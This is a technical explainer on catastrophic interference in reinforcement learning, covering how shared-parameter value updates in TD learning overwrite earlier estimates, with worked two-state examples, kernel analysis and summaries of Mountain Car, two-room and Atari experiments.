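# Catastrophic Interference in Online Value-Function Approximation: How One Update Can Overwrite Earlier Learning

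## What is catastrophic interference, and how does an online agent learn values?

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, occurs when new learning destroys earlier learning. It affects systems that store everything they learn in one shared set of adjustable numbers, especially artificial neural networks. Training on new material changes the numbers that encoded the old material, so the system gives wrong answers on the old material. Psychologists first described the problem in networks that learned one list of facts after another.

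Catastrophic interference also arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Many agents estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation, and an agent that learns online revises those estimates after every step. If the estimates share parameters, revising the estimate for one situation also shifts the estimates for others. A long run of revisions in one part of the problem can then overwrite what the agent had learned about the rest.

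### States, rewards and values

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes a state s (the position and velocity of a car, say), takes an action a, and receives a number, the reward r, together with the next state s′. These four items make up one transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones scaled down:

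G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. A discount of 1, which means no scaling, is safe for tasks that are sure to end.

The value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, when the agent follows its policy from there on. The agent does not know the true values and has to estimate them. The simplest method for doing so while acting is TD(0), short for one-step temporal-difference learning. In its plainest form it keeps a table with one estimate V(s) per state, and after each transition it computes the TD error δ and moves one entry:

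δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The step size α, a small positive number, sets what fraction of the error the update corrects.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, illustrates the rule with a drive home from work. The "reward" on each leg is the number of minutes it took, so the value of a state is the time still to go. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later the driver reaches the car, finds that it is raining, and expects the rest of the trip to take 35 minutes. With γ = 1, the TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for "leaving the office" rises from 30 to 31, and no other entry in the table changes.

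The target in that step, 40 minutes, is partly a guess, because the 35 minutes came from the driver's own table. Building a target from current predictions is called bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo method instead waits until the driver gets home, after 43 minutes, and then moves the estimate toward the actual time. Bootstrapping lets the driver learn during the drive, and it also works in tasks that never end.

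With a table and a fixed policy, TD(0) converges to the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating because recent targets always weigh most. At α = 0.1, an entry reflects roughly its last ten targets, so the influence of older targets fades even in a table. But an entry changes only when the agent revisits its state, so updates to other states can't change it directly.

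### Why large problems need shared parameters

A table is impractical for large problems. Sutton and Barto note that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe, so a table with an entry for each image would not fit in memory. The agent would also have to visit each state, usually several times, to fill in its entry, and in a large task nearly every state it meets is new. It needs some way to use what it learned in similar states.

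Designers therefore replace the table with a function v(s), computed from a list of weights w that is much shorter than the list of states. The TD(0) update now acts on the weights:

w ← w + αδ∇v(s)

Here α and δ mean what they did before, with v in place of V. The gradient of the estimate, ∇v(s), gives the rate at which v(s) increases as each weight increases. The update therefore makes the largest changes to the weights that most affect the estimate for the state just visited. The target also depends on the weights, but TD(0) ignores that dependence, so the textbook calls it a "semi-gradient" method. A table is the special case in which each state has its own weight, so the gradient is 1 for that weight and 0 for all the others. In every other case, some weights affect the estimates for several states, so an update for one state can also change the estimates for others.

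Even when learning goes well, a value function with far fewer weights than states cannot fit every state exactly, and improving one estimate generally makes others worse. This is one reason to update in small steps, because removing the whole error on each example would keep upsetting the balance among all the others.

How far an update's effect reaches depends on the kind of function. Tile coding, an older method that is still a useful baseline, fixes the reach in advance. It lays several slightly offset grids over the state space, and each state falls into exactly one tile per grid. The state's estimated value is the sum of those tiles' weights. Four grids of 4 × 4 tiles give 64 weights, of which each state uses four. With α = 1/40, an update moves the visited state's estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The estimate for a neighbor that shares three of the four tiles moves three quarters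 as far, and the estimate for a state that shares none does not change.

In tile coding, the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With four tiles per dimension, two dimensions need 16 tiles and ten need more than a million. Some techniques save memory, but Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, conclude that such exhaustive partitions ultimately do not scale.

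A neural network does scale, because it constructs its own features. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a nonlinear function. One common kind of unit outputs zero below a threshold and increases linearly above it. Ghiassian and colleagues point out that when such a unit receives raw observations, it is active for everything on one side of a plane dividing the input space. Its weights therefore affect the value estimates for states that are very far apart. This broad generalization lets a network assign a sensible value to an image it has never processed, but no designer has set in advance how far the generalization extends.

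### Learning to act, and the standard aids

The drive home was a prediction problem, with a fixed policy. In control problems, the agent also improves its policy. It usually does this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for each action and taking the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random choices for exploration. Sarsa bootstraps from the action the agent takes next, so its target is r + γQ(s′, a′). Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action whether or not the agent takes it, so its target is r + γ max Q(s′, ·). Sarsa is therefore on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy that generates the data, including its exploration. Q-learning is off-policy because it tries to learn the best policy from data that another policy produced.

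Experience replay and target networks are common additions to these methods. Experience replay stores past transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples of them, which breaks up the order in which they occurred. A target network is an older copy of the value network that is kept fixed for a time and used to compute the bootstrapped part of the target, so that the target does not shift with every update. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari video games, combined both with Q-learning.

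With eligibility traces, the agent keeps a decaying sum of recent gradients and uses it in place of ∇v(s), so that one TD error also corrects the value estimates of states it visited shortly before. Traces suit streaming learning, in which the agent learns from each transition once, as it arrives, and then discards it.

### Forgetting, and what it is not

Generalization is any effect, helpful or harmful, that an update has on inputs other than the one that prompted it. Interference is generalization that makes the estimate for another input worse, and it is catastrophic when it is severe enough to destroy earlier learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* that trouble comes when an agent generalizes across two states "that require vastly different behavior".

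Interference occurs in Mountain Car, a small test problem in which an underpowered car has to get over a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and a network tends to give similar values to states where these are similar. But Ghiassian and colleagues observe that the value function has sharp breaks, so two nearby states can have very different values. Correcting the value on one side of a break also changes values on the other side, where the correction is wrong.

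Loss of plasticity is a separate failure in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new, though its old estimates may be intact. An experimenter can detect forgetting by returning to states the agent learned about long ago and comparing its present estimates with the earlier, accurate ones. To test for lost plasticity, the experimenter can give the network new targets and compare the number of updates it needs with the number a newly initialized network needs. The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem can cause the other. For example, freezing every weight prevents forgetting but also prevents any further learning. In the older literature on memory models, this tension is called the stability–plasticity problem.

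Finally, divergence means that the weights and estimates grow without bound. Sutton and Barto trace the danger to combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which they call the "deadly triad". A method that uses only two of these can be made safe, but one that uses all three may diverge. Divergence can occur even when a program updates all states together in regular sweeps, so it does not depend on recent experience crowding out old experience. Conversely, a network that has forgotten half of its task may produce estimates that are wrong but ordinary in size.

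### From lists of sums to a stream of experience

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named catastrophic interference in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it had mastered them, and then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Within five trials on the twos, its score on the ones had dropped from 100 percent to 20 percent. It fell to 1 percent after five more trials and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen imitated that kind of experiment more closely, their network's performance on the first list again dropped abruptly.

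Roger Ratcliff found the same collapse in 1990 in networks of several sizes and types. During the 1990s, Robert French attributed much of it to old and new items activating many of the same internal units, so that learning the new items overwrote weights on which the old ones relied. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that the loss was not always total. A network that failed every test on its first list could often relearn the list quickly, so its weights had retained some of the earlier learning.

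With a fixed dataset, interference is easy to avoid by shuffling the ones and the twos together and training on the mixture. An agent that learns from a stream can't do this unless it stores past data. It can also forget while learning a single task, and Liu and colleagues list three reasons that researchers commonly give. Successive observations are similar, so the agent trains for a while on one small region. Its policy keeps changing, which changes the mix of states it visits. Bootstrapped targets change whenever the estimates behind them change, even for a transition the agent has seen before. Liu and colleagues call these reasons "conventional wisdom" and add that they are hard to verify in complex settings.

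In their own demonstration, the researchers use a deliberately simple environment with two unconnected rooms, each a grid of 20 × 20 cells. The best routes in the two rooms run in opposite directions. The agent observes its position and the room number, so it has all the information it needs to keep the rooms apart. It trains in room one for the first third of the experiment, and then the researchers move it to room two. A DQN agent's performance in room one collapses completely as it trains in room two. Q-learning with tile coding keeps its high performance in room one throughout.

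The abrupt move makes this experiment more like McCloskey and Cohen's two lists than ordinary experience, where an agent moves between regions more slowly and partly through its own actions. The comparison is also deliberately uneven, because the tile coder gives the rooms entirely separate features, which prevents interference but also stops anything learned in one room from helping in the other. The experiment does show that full information about the state is not enough to prevent interference, since the DQN agent could tell the rooms apart and still overwrote its values.

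In their 2018 textbook, Sutton and Barto put this problem first on a list of six that future research would have to address. Deep networks of the time struggled to learn quickly from a raw stream of experience, and Sutton and Barto wrote that most research worked around this limitation, for example with replay buffers, instead of removing it. They saw no reason to think it was insurmountable.

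## How can one update change the value of a state the agent did not visit?

In Liu and colleagues' two-room experiment, the DQN agent lost its values for room one while it trained only in room two. The estimates for both rooms shared the same weights, so an update in room two could also change the values for room one. A short calculation gives the size of that change, and a second one shows when it does harm.

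### How far an update reaches

Suppose the agent visits a state B and computes the TD error δ(B). TD(0) then adds αδ(B)∇v(B) to the weights. The estimate for another state, A, depends on the same weights, and its gradient ∇v(A) gives the rate at which v(A) rises with each of them. For a small step, the change in v(A) is therefore close to the sum, over all weights, of that rate times the change in the weight:

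change in v(A) ≈ αδ(B) × ∇v(A)·∇v(B)

The last factor is the gradient inner product of A and B, written k(A, B). It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. It is large and positive when the weights that raise one estimate also raise the other. It is zero when no weight affects both estimates or when the shared effects cancel out.

When v(B) moves by one unit, v(A) moves by k(A, B)/k(B, B). In tile coding, the gradient is 1 for each tile that contains the state and 0 for every other tile, so k(A, B) is the number of tiles that A and B share. If A shares three of B's four tiles, v(A) therefore moves three quarters as far as v(B). In a table, the ratio is zero for any two different states.

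*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives the same result for Q-learning on batches of data. The change in one value is a sum over all the state–action pairs in the data, where each pair contributes the step size times its frequency, its inner product and its TD error. Each part of the deadly triad affects a different factor in this product. Function approximation supplies the inner products, off-policy data supplies the frequencies, and bootstrapping supplies the targets inside the TD errors. The formula is exact for linear functions. For neural networks, it omits terms that grow with the square of the step, which can outweigh the rest if the step is too large.

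### When the change helps and when it harms

The inner product gives the direction in which v(A) moves, but whether the move is an improvement depends on the error at A. Let δ(A) be the target for A minus v(A), and suppose the target stays put. If v(A) moves by an amount m, the error becomes δ(A) − m, so half the squared error changes by −δ(A)m + ½m². Putting in m = αδ(B)k(A, B) gives

change in error at A ≈ −αδ(A)δ(B)k(A, B) + ½α²δ(B)²k(A, B)²

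When α is small, the first term dominates, so its sign determines whether an update at B helps or harms the estimate at A. If the inner product is positive, as it usually is for similar states, the update helps when both estimates are too low or both are too high, and harms when one is too low and the other too high. A negative inner product reverses both outcomes.

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) uses an example to show why the signs of the TD errors matter. The example is a row of states with no rewards, no discounting and inner products close to 1. If the predictions along the row are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each TD error is +1, and an update at any state also moves the others in the right direction. If the predictions are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the TD errors have the same average size but alternate in sign, so every update moves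 only half of the states in the right direction.

The TD error at A is an imperfect measure because a bootstrapped target can be wrong. In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Interference in Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yao and White (2019) instead measure the error at A against the true value. The rule keeps the same form, and they draw the same conclusion from it, that the inner product alone does not determine whether an update helps or harms.

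The second term in the formula is never negative. It matters most when the agent has already learned A perfectly. Then δ(A) is zero and the first term vanishes, so any update elsewhere that changes v(A) by m raises the error by ½m². After the first such update, δ(A) is no longer zero, and another update in the same direction also raises the error through the first term.

The second term can also make an update increase the error at A when the sign rule classifies that update as helpful. If v(A) is 1 below its target and the update at B raises it by 3, it ends up 2 above the target. A neural network has another second-order term, which comes from the curvature of the value function at A. This term is proportional to δ(A), so it too vanishes at a perfectly learned state.

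### A worked example with two states

Suppose that states A and B each end the episode, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 0. Their targets are therefore 10 and 0, with no bootstrapping. The value function is linear, v(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the state's features. State A has features (1, 0) and B has features (0.8, 0.6). The gradient of v with respect to the weights is the feature vector, so k(A, B) = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, while k(A, A) and k(B, B) both equal 1.

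The agent began with weights of zero and trained only on A, which brought its weights to (10, 0). Its estimate for A is 10, which is correct. Its estimate for B is 8, which comes entirely from generalization and is far too high.

Now the agent visits B, with α = 0.5. The TD error is 0 − 8 = −8, and the weights change by 0.5 × (−8) × (0.8, 0.6) = (−3.2, −2.4). The new weights are (6.8, −2.4). The estimate for B falls to 0.8 × 6.8 − 0.6 × 2.4 = 4, halfway to its target, but the estimate for A falls from 10 to 6.8. The first formula gives the same change for A, 0.5 × (−8) × 0.8 = −3.2.

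If the agent keeps visiting B, the error at B halves with each visit and the estimate for A keeps falling. The last column of this table shows the same updates with orthogonal features (features whose inner product is zero).

| Updates at B | v(B) | v(A) | v(A) with orthogonal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Very many | 0 | 3.6 | 10 |

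The first update reduces the total squared error over the two states from 64 to about 26. But the second update raises it to 27, and it ends up at about 41. A smaller step size α delays this increase but does not change the final error, because lowering v(B) by 8 lowers v(A) by 8 × k(A, B)/k(B, B) = 6.4, however many updates that takes.

The value function can fit both states. With weights (10, −13.33), v(A) is 10 and v(B) is 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 13.33 = 0. The agent approaches these weights if it alternates between the states. Each visit to B lowers both weights, and each visit to A restores only the first, so the second weight keeps falling until it cancels the first weight's contribution to v(B). After 20 alternating visits to each state, starting with B, v(A) is about 9.8 and v(B) about 0.3. If the agent instead makes 20 visits to A and then 20 to B, v(A) ends at 3.6. Both runs use the same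 data and the same number of updates, so the difference comes from the order of the visits.

The approximator would lack capacity if both states instead used only the first feature, with values of 1 and 0.8. No weight could then give 10 for one state and 0 for the other, whatever order the agent visited them in.

Long blocks of visits lie between these extremes. Suppose the agent returns to A after its long stay at B and trains there until v(A) is 10 again. The estimate for B rises only to 5.12, instead of 8, because the second weight keeps its value from the training at B. A second long stay at B then lowers v(A) to 5.9, and a third, after more training at A, lowers it only to 7.4. The agent eventually converges, but at the end of each block its estimate for the other state is wrong. The weights retain part of the earlier learning even when the estimate is very inaccurate, much as Hetherington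 and Seidenberg found with relearning.

For the orthogonal case, let B have features (0, 1) and start from weights (10, 8), which give the same initial estimates. An update at B now changes only the second weight, so v(A) stays at 10. The drawback is that updates at A no longer change v(B). If the reward at B had been 8, the agent with overlapping features would have had the correct estimate for B before first visiting it.

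### The neural tangent kernel

With a linear function, the inner products depend only on the features, so updates don't change them. A neural network's gradient also depends on its current weights, so its inner products can change with every update. The function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their gradients is called the neural tangent kernel, a name Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

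Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, give two conditions a kernel would need to meet for learning without forgetting. First, k(B, B) must be nonzero so that the agent can correct its error at B. Second, k(A, B) should be zero for every other state A. A table meets both conditions but does not generalize, so they relax the second to require only that k(A, B) be close to zero when A and B are dissimilar.

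Achiam and colleagues give an even stricter condition, which guarantees that linear Q-learning converges. At a discount of 0.99, with all state–action pairs visited equally often, the absolute values of a pair's inner products with all other pairs must sum to no more than 1/199 of its inner product with itself. They call the condition "extremely restrictive". It is sufficient but not necessary, so methods that violate it often still work. It also concerns divergence rather than forgetting, though large inner products between different states contribute to both.

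How large are these inner products in a neural network? For a network with one hidden layer, the kernel has a simple form. Each hidden unit i computes a weighted sum of the observation plus a constant, zᵢ, and passes it through a nonlinear function σ. The network then adds up the results using output weights uᵢ. Lan and colleagues show that the kernel is a sum of two parts. With A and B standing for the two observations, it is

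k(A, B) = Σ σ(zᵢ(A)) σ(zᵢ(B)) + (A·B + 1) Σ uᵢ² σ′(zᵢ(A)) σ′(zᵢ(B))

where σ′ is the slope of σ. (Their printed formula multiplies the second sum by the total of all the squared output weights. Working through the derivation gives each unit its own uᵢ², as here.) The first part comes from training the output weights and matches the linear case, with the hidden units as features. The second comes from training the hidden units themselves.

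Sparse features, an old remedy for interference, keep the first part small. If most hidden units output zero for any given state, dissimilar states rarely have active units in common. But sparse features don't necessarily keep the second part small, because a unit can output zero and still have a nonzero slope. A tanh unit, for example, has its steepest slope where its output is zero, so it adds nothing to the first part there but a good deal to the second. Lan and colleagues conclude that sparse features are enough for linear functions but not for networks that learn their features, so they designed units whose slopes are also mostly zero.

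### Why one unit affects half of the input space

The threshold units in the earlier description of a neural network are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. An inactive ReLU has zero output and zero slope, so it adds nothing to either part of the kernel. However, each unit is active over far too large a region for this to keep updates local.

A ReLU is active wherever zᵢ, a weighted sum of the observation's components plus a constant, is positive. With two inputs, the points where zᵢ equals zero form a straight line, and the unit is active everywhere on one side of it, however far away. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the active region is still a half-space. A tile, by contrast, is active only within a region bounded on all sides.

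Two distant states therefore have many active units in common. Suppose a network has random weights and zero biases, so every dividing line passes through the origin. Each state then activates about half of the units, and two states whose directions from the origin are at right angles still share about half of their active units. Training can move and tilt the lines, but no single unit can enclose a region. Ghiassian and colleagues mapped the responses of first-layer units after 500 episodes of Mountain Car. In the network that received raw observations, the units they show responded across large parts of the state space. A network with tile-coded inputs also had some units that responded only in small areas.

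A network with a single hidden unit is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the input is one number x, the hidden unit outputs x + 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the output weight is 1. The value estimate is then 0.5 at x = −0.5 and 1.5 at x = 0.5. The inner product of the gradients at these two states is 1.5, and so is the inner product of the gradient at −0.5 with itself. So to first order, an update at −0.5 changes both estimates by the same amount.

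Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, computed the kernels of larger networks over inputs between 0 and 1. Both ReLU and tanh networks had large inner products between different inputs.

### Similar observations, different values

Broad inner products do little damage when nearby states have similar values. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues note in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most kinds of function approximation assume this similarity. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), describes the effect of one state's update on another's prediction as a built-in assumption about which states have similar values.

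Mountain Car breaks the assumption that nearby states have similar values. A state consists of the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the car passes the finish near the top of the hill, and there is no discounting, so a state's value is minus the number of steps left. If two cars are at the same point on the final slope and one has just enough speed to finish, it does so in a few steps. The other, slightly slower, needs many more because it rolls back, climbs the opposite slope and tries again. When Lyle and colleagues plotted the values of a near-optimal policy, they found smooth regions separated by sharp breaks of this kind.

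The sign rule explains why a network has trouble at such a break. Until the network has learned the break, it gives both cars roughly the same value, which is too low for the fast car and too high for the slow one. Their errors have opposite signs and the inner product of their gradients is large and positive, so each update for one car makes the estimate for the other worse.

The units of measurement can make this worse. The second part of the kernel contains the factor A·B + 1, where A·B is the product of the two positions plus the product of the two velocities. If the network receives raw positions and velocities, the velocities contribute at most 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005. This factor therefore barely distinguishes even two cars moving at full speed in opposite directions, though velocity often decides which side of the break a car is on.

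Similar gradients also make differences between the values of states slow to learn, even when the order of the data is not a problem. In the two-state example, if the agent visits both states equally often, the average of the errors at A and B shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.8. The difference between the errors shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.8, which is nine times slower. With an inner product of 0.99, it would shrink 199 times more slowly than the average. Yang and colleagues describe the same effect in networks as "spectral bias", in which the network fits broad trends in the value function early and sharp local changes late.

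They demonstrated it on a toy problem in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the value function is jagged. A network with four layers of 400 units fitted the values badly after 400 passes through a fixed dataset. The fit was also poor when the researchers trained the network directly on the correct values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. Making the network three times deeper did not help. But the original network fitted well after 2,000 passes, so it had enough capacity and needed only more updates. The experiment involved no stream of experience and so no forgetting. An online agent faces a harder task, though, because it must make the same fine distinctions from data that it sees once and in an inconvenient order.

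### How the kernel changes during training

Inner products can change quickly in the single-unit network. One update at x = 0.5, with α = 0.1 and a TD error of −2, lowers the output weight from 1 to 0.7, the input weight from 1 to 0.9 and the constant from 1 to 0.8. The inner product between the states at −0.5 and 0.5 drops from 1.5 to about 0.8. The first-order formula predicts that the estimate at −0.5 will fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but it actually falls to 0.245. The formula is therefore fairly accurate for this update, but using the original inner product for the next update would give a misleading prediction.

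Bengio and colleagues show that, to first order, an update at B changes the kernel k(A, B) in proportion to the TD error at B and to the curvature of the value function at both states. A linear value function has no curvature, so its kernel stays constant.

In large networks, training tends to make updates more local. Lyle and colleagues tested this on DQN agents learning Atari games. For each of many transitions, they took one training step on that transition alone and recorded how the predictions changed at many other states. Early in training, a step for one state changed the predictions for most of the others. After about 5 million frames, agents in games with frequent rewards made updates that resembled those of a lookup table, while agents trained without any reward still made broad updates. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues report that average inner products hardly changed after the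 first few passes through the data. The two findings are compatible if most of the change comes early. The studies also measured different quantities, and an average can hold steady while the distribution across pairs of states shifts.

An agent can forget even when its updates are more local. If the inner product is small, each update still changes v(A) a little, and thousands of updates from states in one region can all push it in the same direction. Lan and colleagues found that ordinary networks were somewhat local, but not enough to prevent forgetting.

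Lyle and colleagues recorded actual changes in the predictions rather than inner products because the optimizers commonly used to train deep networks can make the inner product an inaccurate measure of the change at A. These optimizers use momentum, which adds part of the updates for earlier states to the update for B, and they adapt the step size for each weight. As a result, the weights no longer move along ∇v(B).

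*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) studies TD learning in the limit of infinitely wide layers, assuming a deterministic environment and targets from a frozen copy of the network. In this limit the kernel stays constant throughout training, even as one batch of data replaces another. It is also invertible, so the network can fit any values on a finite number of distinct states. Even with this capacity, its final estimates depend on which batches it trains on and in what order.

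## Why does learning from a stream of experience erase what was learned before?

In the two-state example, the agent forgot much less when it alternated between the states than when it visited them in long blocks. An agent that learns from a stream cannot freely choose the order of its states. The environment limits which states can follow one another, and the agent's policy determines which of them do. As a result, the agent tends to spend long periods in one region without visiting the rest.

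### Runs of similar transitions

A car climbing the hill in Mountain Car passes through many states that differ only slightly in position and velocity. The network's gradients at these states are similar, and its estimates for them are often wrong in the same direction, so successive updates change the weights in much the same way. If each update shifts the estimate for another state A by 0.01 in the same direction, a hundred updates move it by 1. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the estimate would typically end up about 0.1 from where it started. If the estimate for A was accurate before these updates, shifts in the same direction therefore make its squared error about a hundred times larger than random shifts would.

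The push weakens as the estimates in the current region improve, which is why v(A) in the two-state example stopped falling at 3.6. But an agent that keeps entering states it has not yet learned about continues to produce large TD errors, which renew the push.

*Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes this effect in PPO, a popular method that adjusts the policy directly and trains a value network alongside it. Correlated transitions produce gradients that "point in nearly the same direction update after update". Running several copies of the environment in parallel reduces the correlation because each copy is at a different point in a different episode, but an agent with only one stream of experience cannot do this.

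An experimenter can separate this cause from changes in the policy by keeping the policy fixed. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) did this in Mountain Car, where TD(0) learned the values of a fixed policy from transitions in their original order. The researchers measured how far the estimates for recently visited states drifted during later updates. They compared neural networks with linear functions whose features each respond only near one point. The estimates hardly drifted when these features were narrow, but drifted more when the features were widened so that more states shared them. Because the agent only predicted values, neither exploration nor a changing policy can explain the result. Some of the drift may have been helpful, however.

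Correlated data can also slow learning in other ways, so poor learning from a stream does not prove that an agent is forgetting. *Consequences of Slow Neural Dynamics for Incremental Learning* (2020) found that ordinary networks, with no agent or policy involved, learned to sort inputs into categories more slowly when successive training examples were alike. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) tested several deep reinforcement learning methods on moving a point to a goal. It made the transitions more correlated by making the point harder to control, until it could move along only one axis. This could prevent learning completely, but an agent that never reaches informative states has little to forget, so the result points to problems with control and exploration, not interference.

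### States the agent stops visiting

Interference does lasting damage only if the agent fails to return in time to repair it. Suppose that updates elsewhere shift v(A) by an amount d per step, always in the same direction, and that each visit to A removes a fraction a of the error there. If the agent visits A once every T steps, the error settles at a level where each visit removes as much as the absence adds:

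error just before each visit = dT/a

With d = 0.001 and a = 0.1, the error is 0.1 if the agent returns every 10 steps and 10 if it returns every 1,000, even though the network and step size are the same. The second figure is probably too high, because in practice the drift would level off during a long absence.

As an agent learns, it changes how often it visits each state. Once it has mastered the opening of a game, it gets through it quickly and spends most of its time in later parts. The change can be abrupt. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that in a typical setup, such as DQN on Atari games, a handful of updates changes the highest-valued action in a large fraction of states.

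If interference makes an action look too good, the agent tries it, receives less reward than estimated, and corrects the estimate. But if a good action comes to look worse than an alternative, the agent takes the good action only when exploring, so the error can persist long after the updates that caused it.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured how a coding agent's performance changed on tasks it no longer revisited. The researchers tested the agent at step 350 of its training on tasks that had already left the training set, and again at step 500. Between the two tests, its mean reward fell by about 0.10 in each of three collections of tasks, and the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from about 0.87 to 0.70. The usual training statistics did not show this loss because they covered only the tasks still in use.

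Some of this loss came from badly formatted or truncated output, which scores −1. In one collection, such attempts rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. If a success scores 1, that increase explains at most about 0.04 points of the drop in average score. The rest seems to have come from the agent getting worse at the tasks. This agent learned a policy rather than a value function, but its losses occurred where training no longer corrected it.

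### Switching an agent between regions

The Two-Room experiment by Liu and colleagues rules out several other explanations because the researchers, not the agent, chose the room. The DQN agent had already learned good routes through room one, so a failure to explore cannot explain why it later lost them. Loss of plasticity cannot explain this either, because it would not have erased the values for room one. The move alone did no harm, since the tile coder made the same move and kept its performance.

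Liu and colleagues also studied agents in two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), where the agent's own behavior determines what it experiences. They acknowledge that they did not carefully control for exploration or the contents of the replay buffer in these experiments, and that interference may be confounded with a declining capacity to learn.

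Switching an agent back and forth between tasks tests plasticity more directly. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a PPO agent on a grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80 percent of the time. The researchers then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the obstacle grid fell to 10 percent or less, and repeated the cycle. The agent forgot and relearned the obstacle grid in every cycle, so it was forgetting without losing the ability to learn.

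In six of the runs, forgetting also took longer as training went on. Similarly, in the two-state example, each long stay at B did less damage than the one before. But the two grids are separate tasks, so this experiment cannot show that a single task causes such cycles.

### Slow learning in a single task

Within one task, an agent may keep relearning what its updates overwrite, so interference can show up as slow learning instead of a visible collapse in performance. Slow learning can also have other causes, such as ill-conditioning, in which the error is far more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. A step size small enough to keep updates stable for the sensitive combinations is then too small to make fast progress on the rest.

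Baddeley (2008), in *Reinforcement learning in continuous time and space*, compared these two explanations on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. A network learned the value function using TD learning with eligibility traces. Plain gradient descent succeeded but took a long time. Baddeley then tried a remedy for each suspected cause:

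- **Vario-eta**, a remedy for ill-conditioning, gives each weight its own step size, with smaller steps for weights whose gradients vary more. It destabilized learning, which then failed to converge.
- **Pseudopattern rehearsal**, a remedy for interference, feeds artificial inputs to the network and records its outputs. It then trains the network on these pairs along with the new data, which discourages changes elsewhere. It made learning drastically faster.

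Baddeley concluded that interference was a greater problem than ill-conditioning in this task. The success of rehearsal is good evidence for this, because the artificial pairs come from the network itself and add no information about the pendulum. Rehearsal also tends to hold the network's outputs in place, so it is unlikely to have worked by restoring lost plasticity. The failure of vario-eta is weaker evidence. Adapting step sizes can destabilize TD learning, so the method could have failed even if ill-conditioning was a real problem. The study also covers only one task.

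### Plateaus in Atari games

In many Atari games, an agent's score rises quickly and then stops improving. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) tests whether these plateaus occur because learning about later parts of a game damages the values learned for earlier parts.

They began with *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves through a series of rooms and rarely earns points. Their agent was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with an added reward for exploration. It soon reached a score of 6,600 and stayed there. They then trained a second agent that began every episode where the first had stalled. This second agent had its own copy of the network and trained only on what happened after that point, so its updates could not damage the first agent's values. It reached scores as high as 14,500.

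To repeat the test across the full set of Atari games, they needed an automatic way to choose the starting point. They took a trajectory from the trained agent's replay buffer and used the earliest state at which the score was highest. For Rainbow without the exploration reward, the second agent did better in 75 percent of games. With plain DQN, it did better in 74 percent, and the median gain was 17 percent. The gains extended to *Breakout* and *Asterix*, which have no series of rooms. The researchers also gave Rainbow more training and a larger network:

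| Change to the Rainbow agent | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Second agent, starting from one state | 25.0% |
| Second agent, starting from several states | 11.9% |
| One agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
| One agent, twice the network capacity | 7.4% in the main text, none in an appendix |

Starting from several states gave a smaller median gain but helped in a larger share of games. Fedus and colleagues suggest that a single starting state is sometimes one the agent cannot escape.

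Training time and capacity do not explain the 25 percent gain. The second agent gained as much in 5 million frames as the first did in an extra 200 million. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training a single agent for longer or giving it a larger network did not reliably get it past its plateau.

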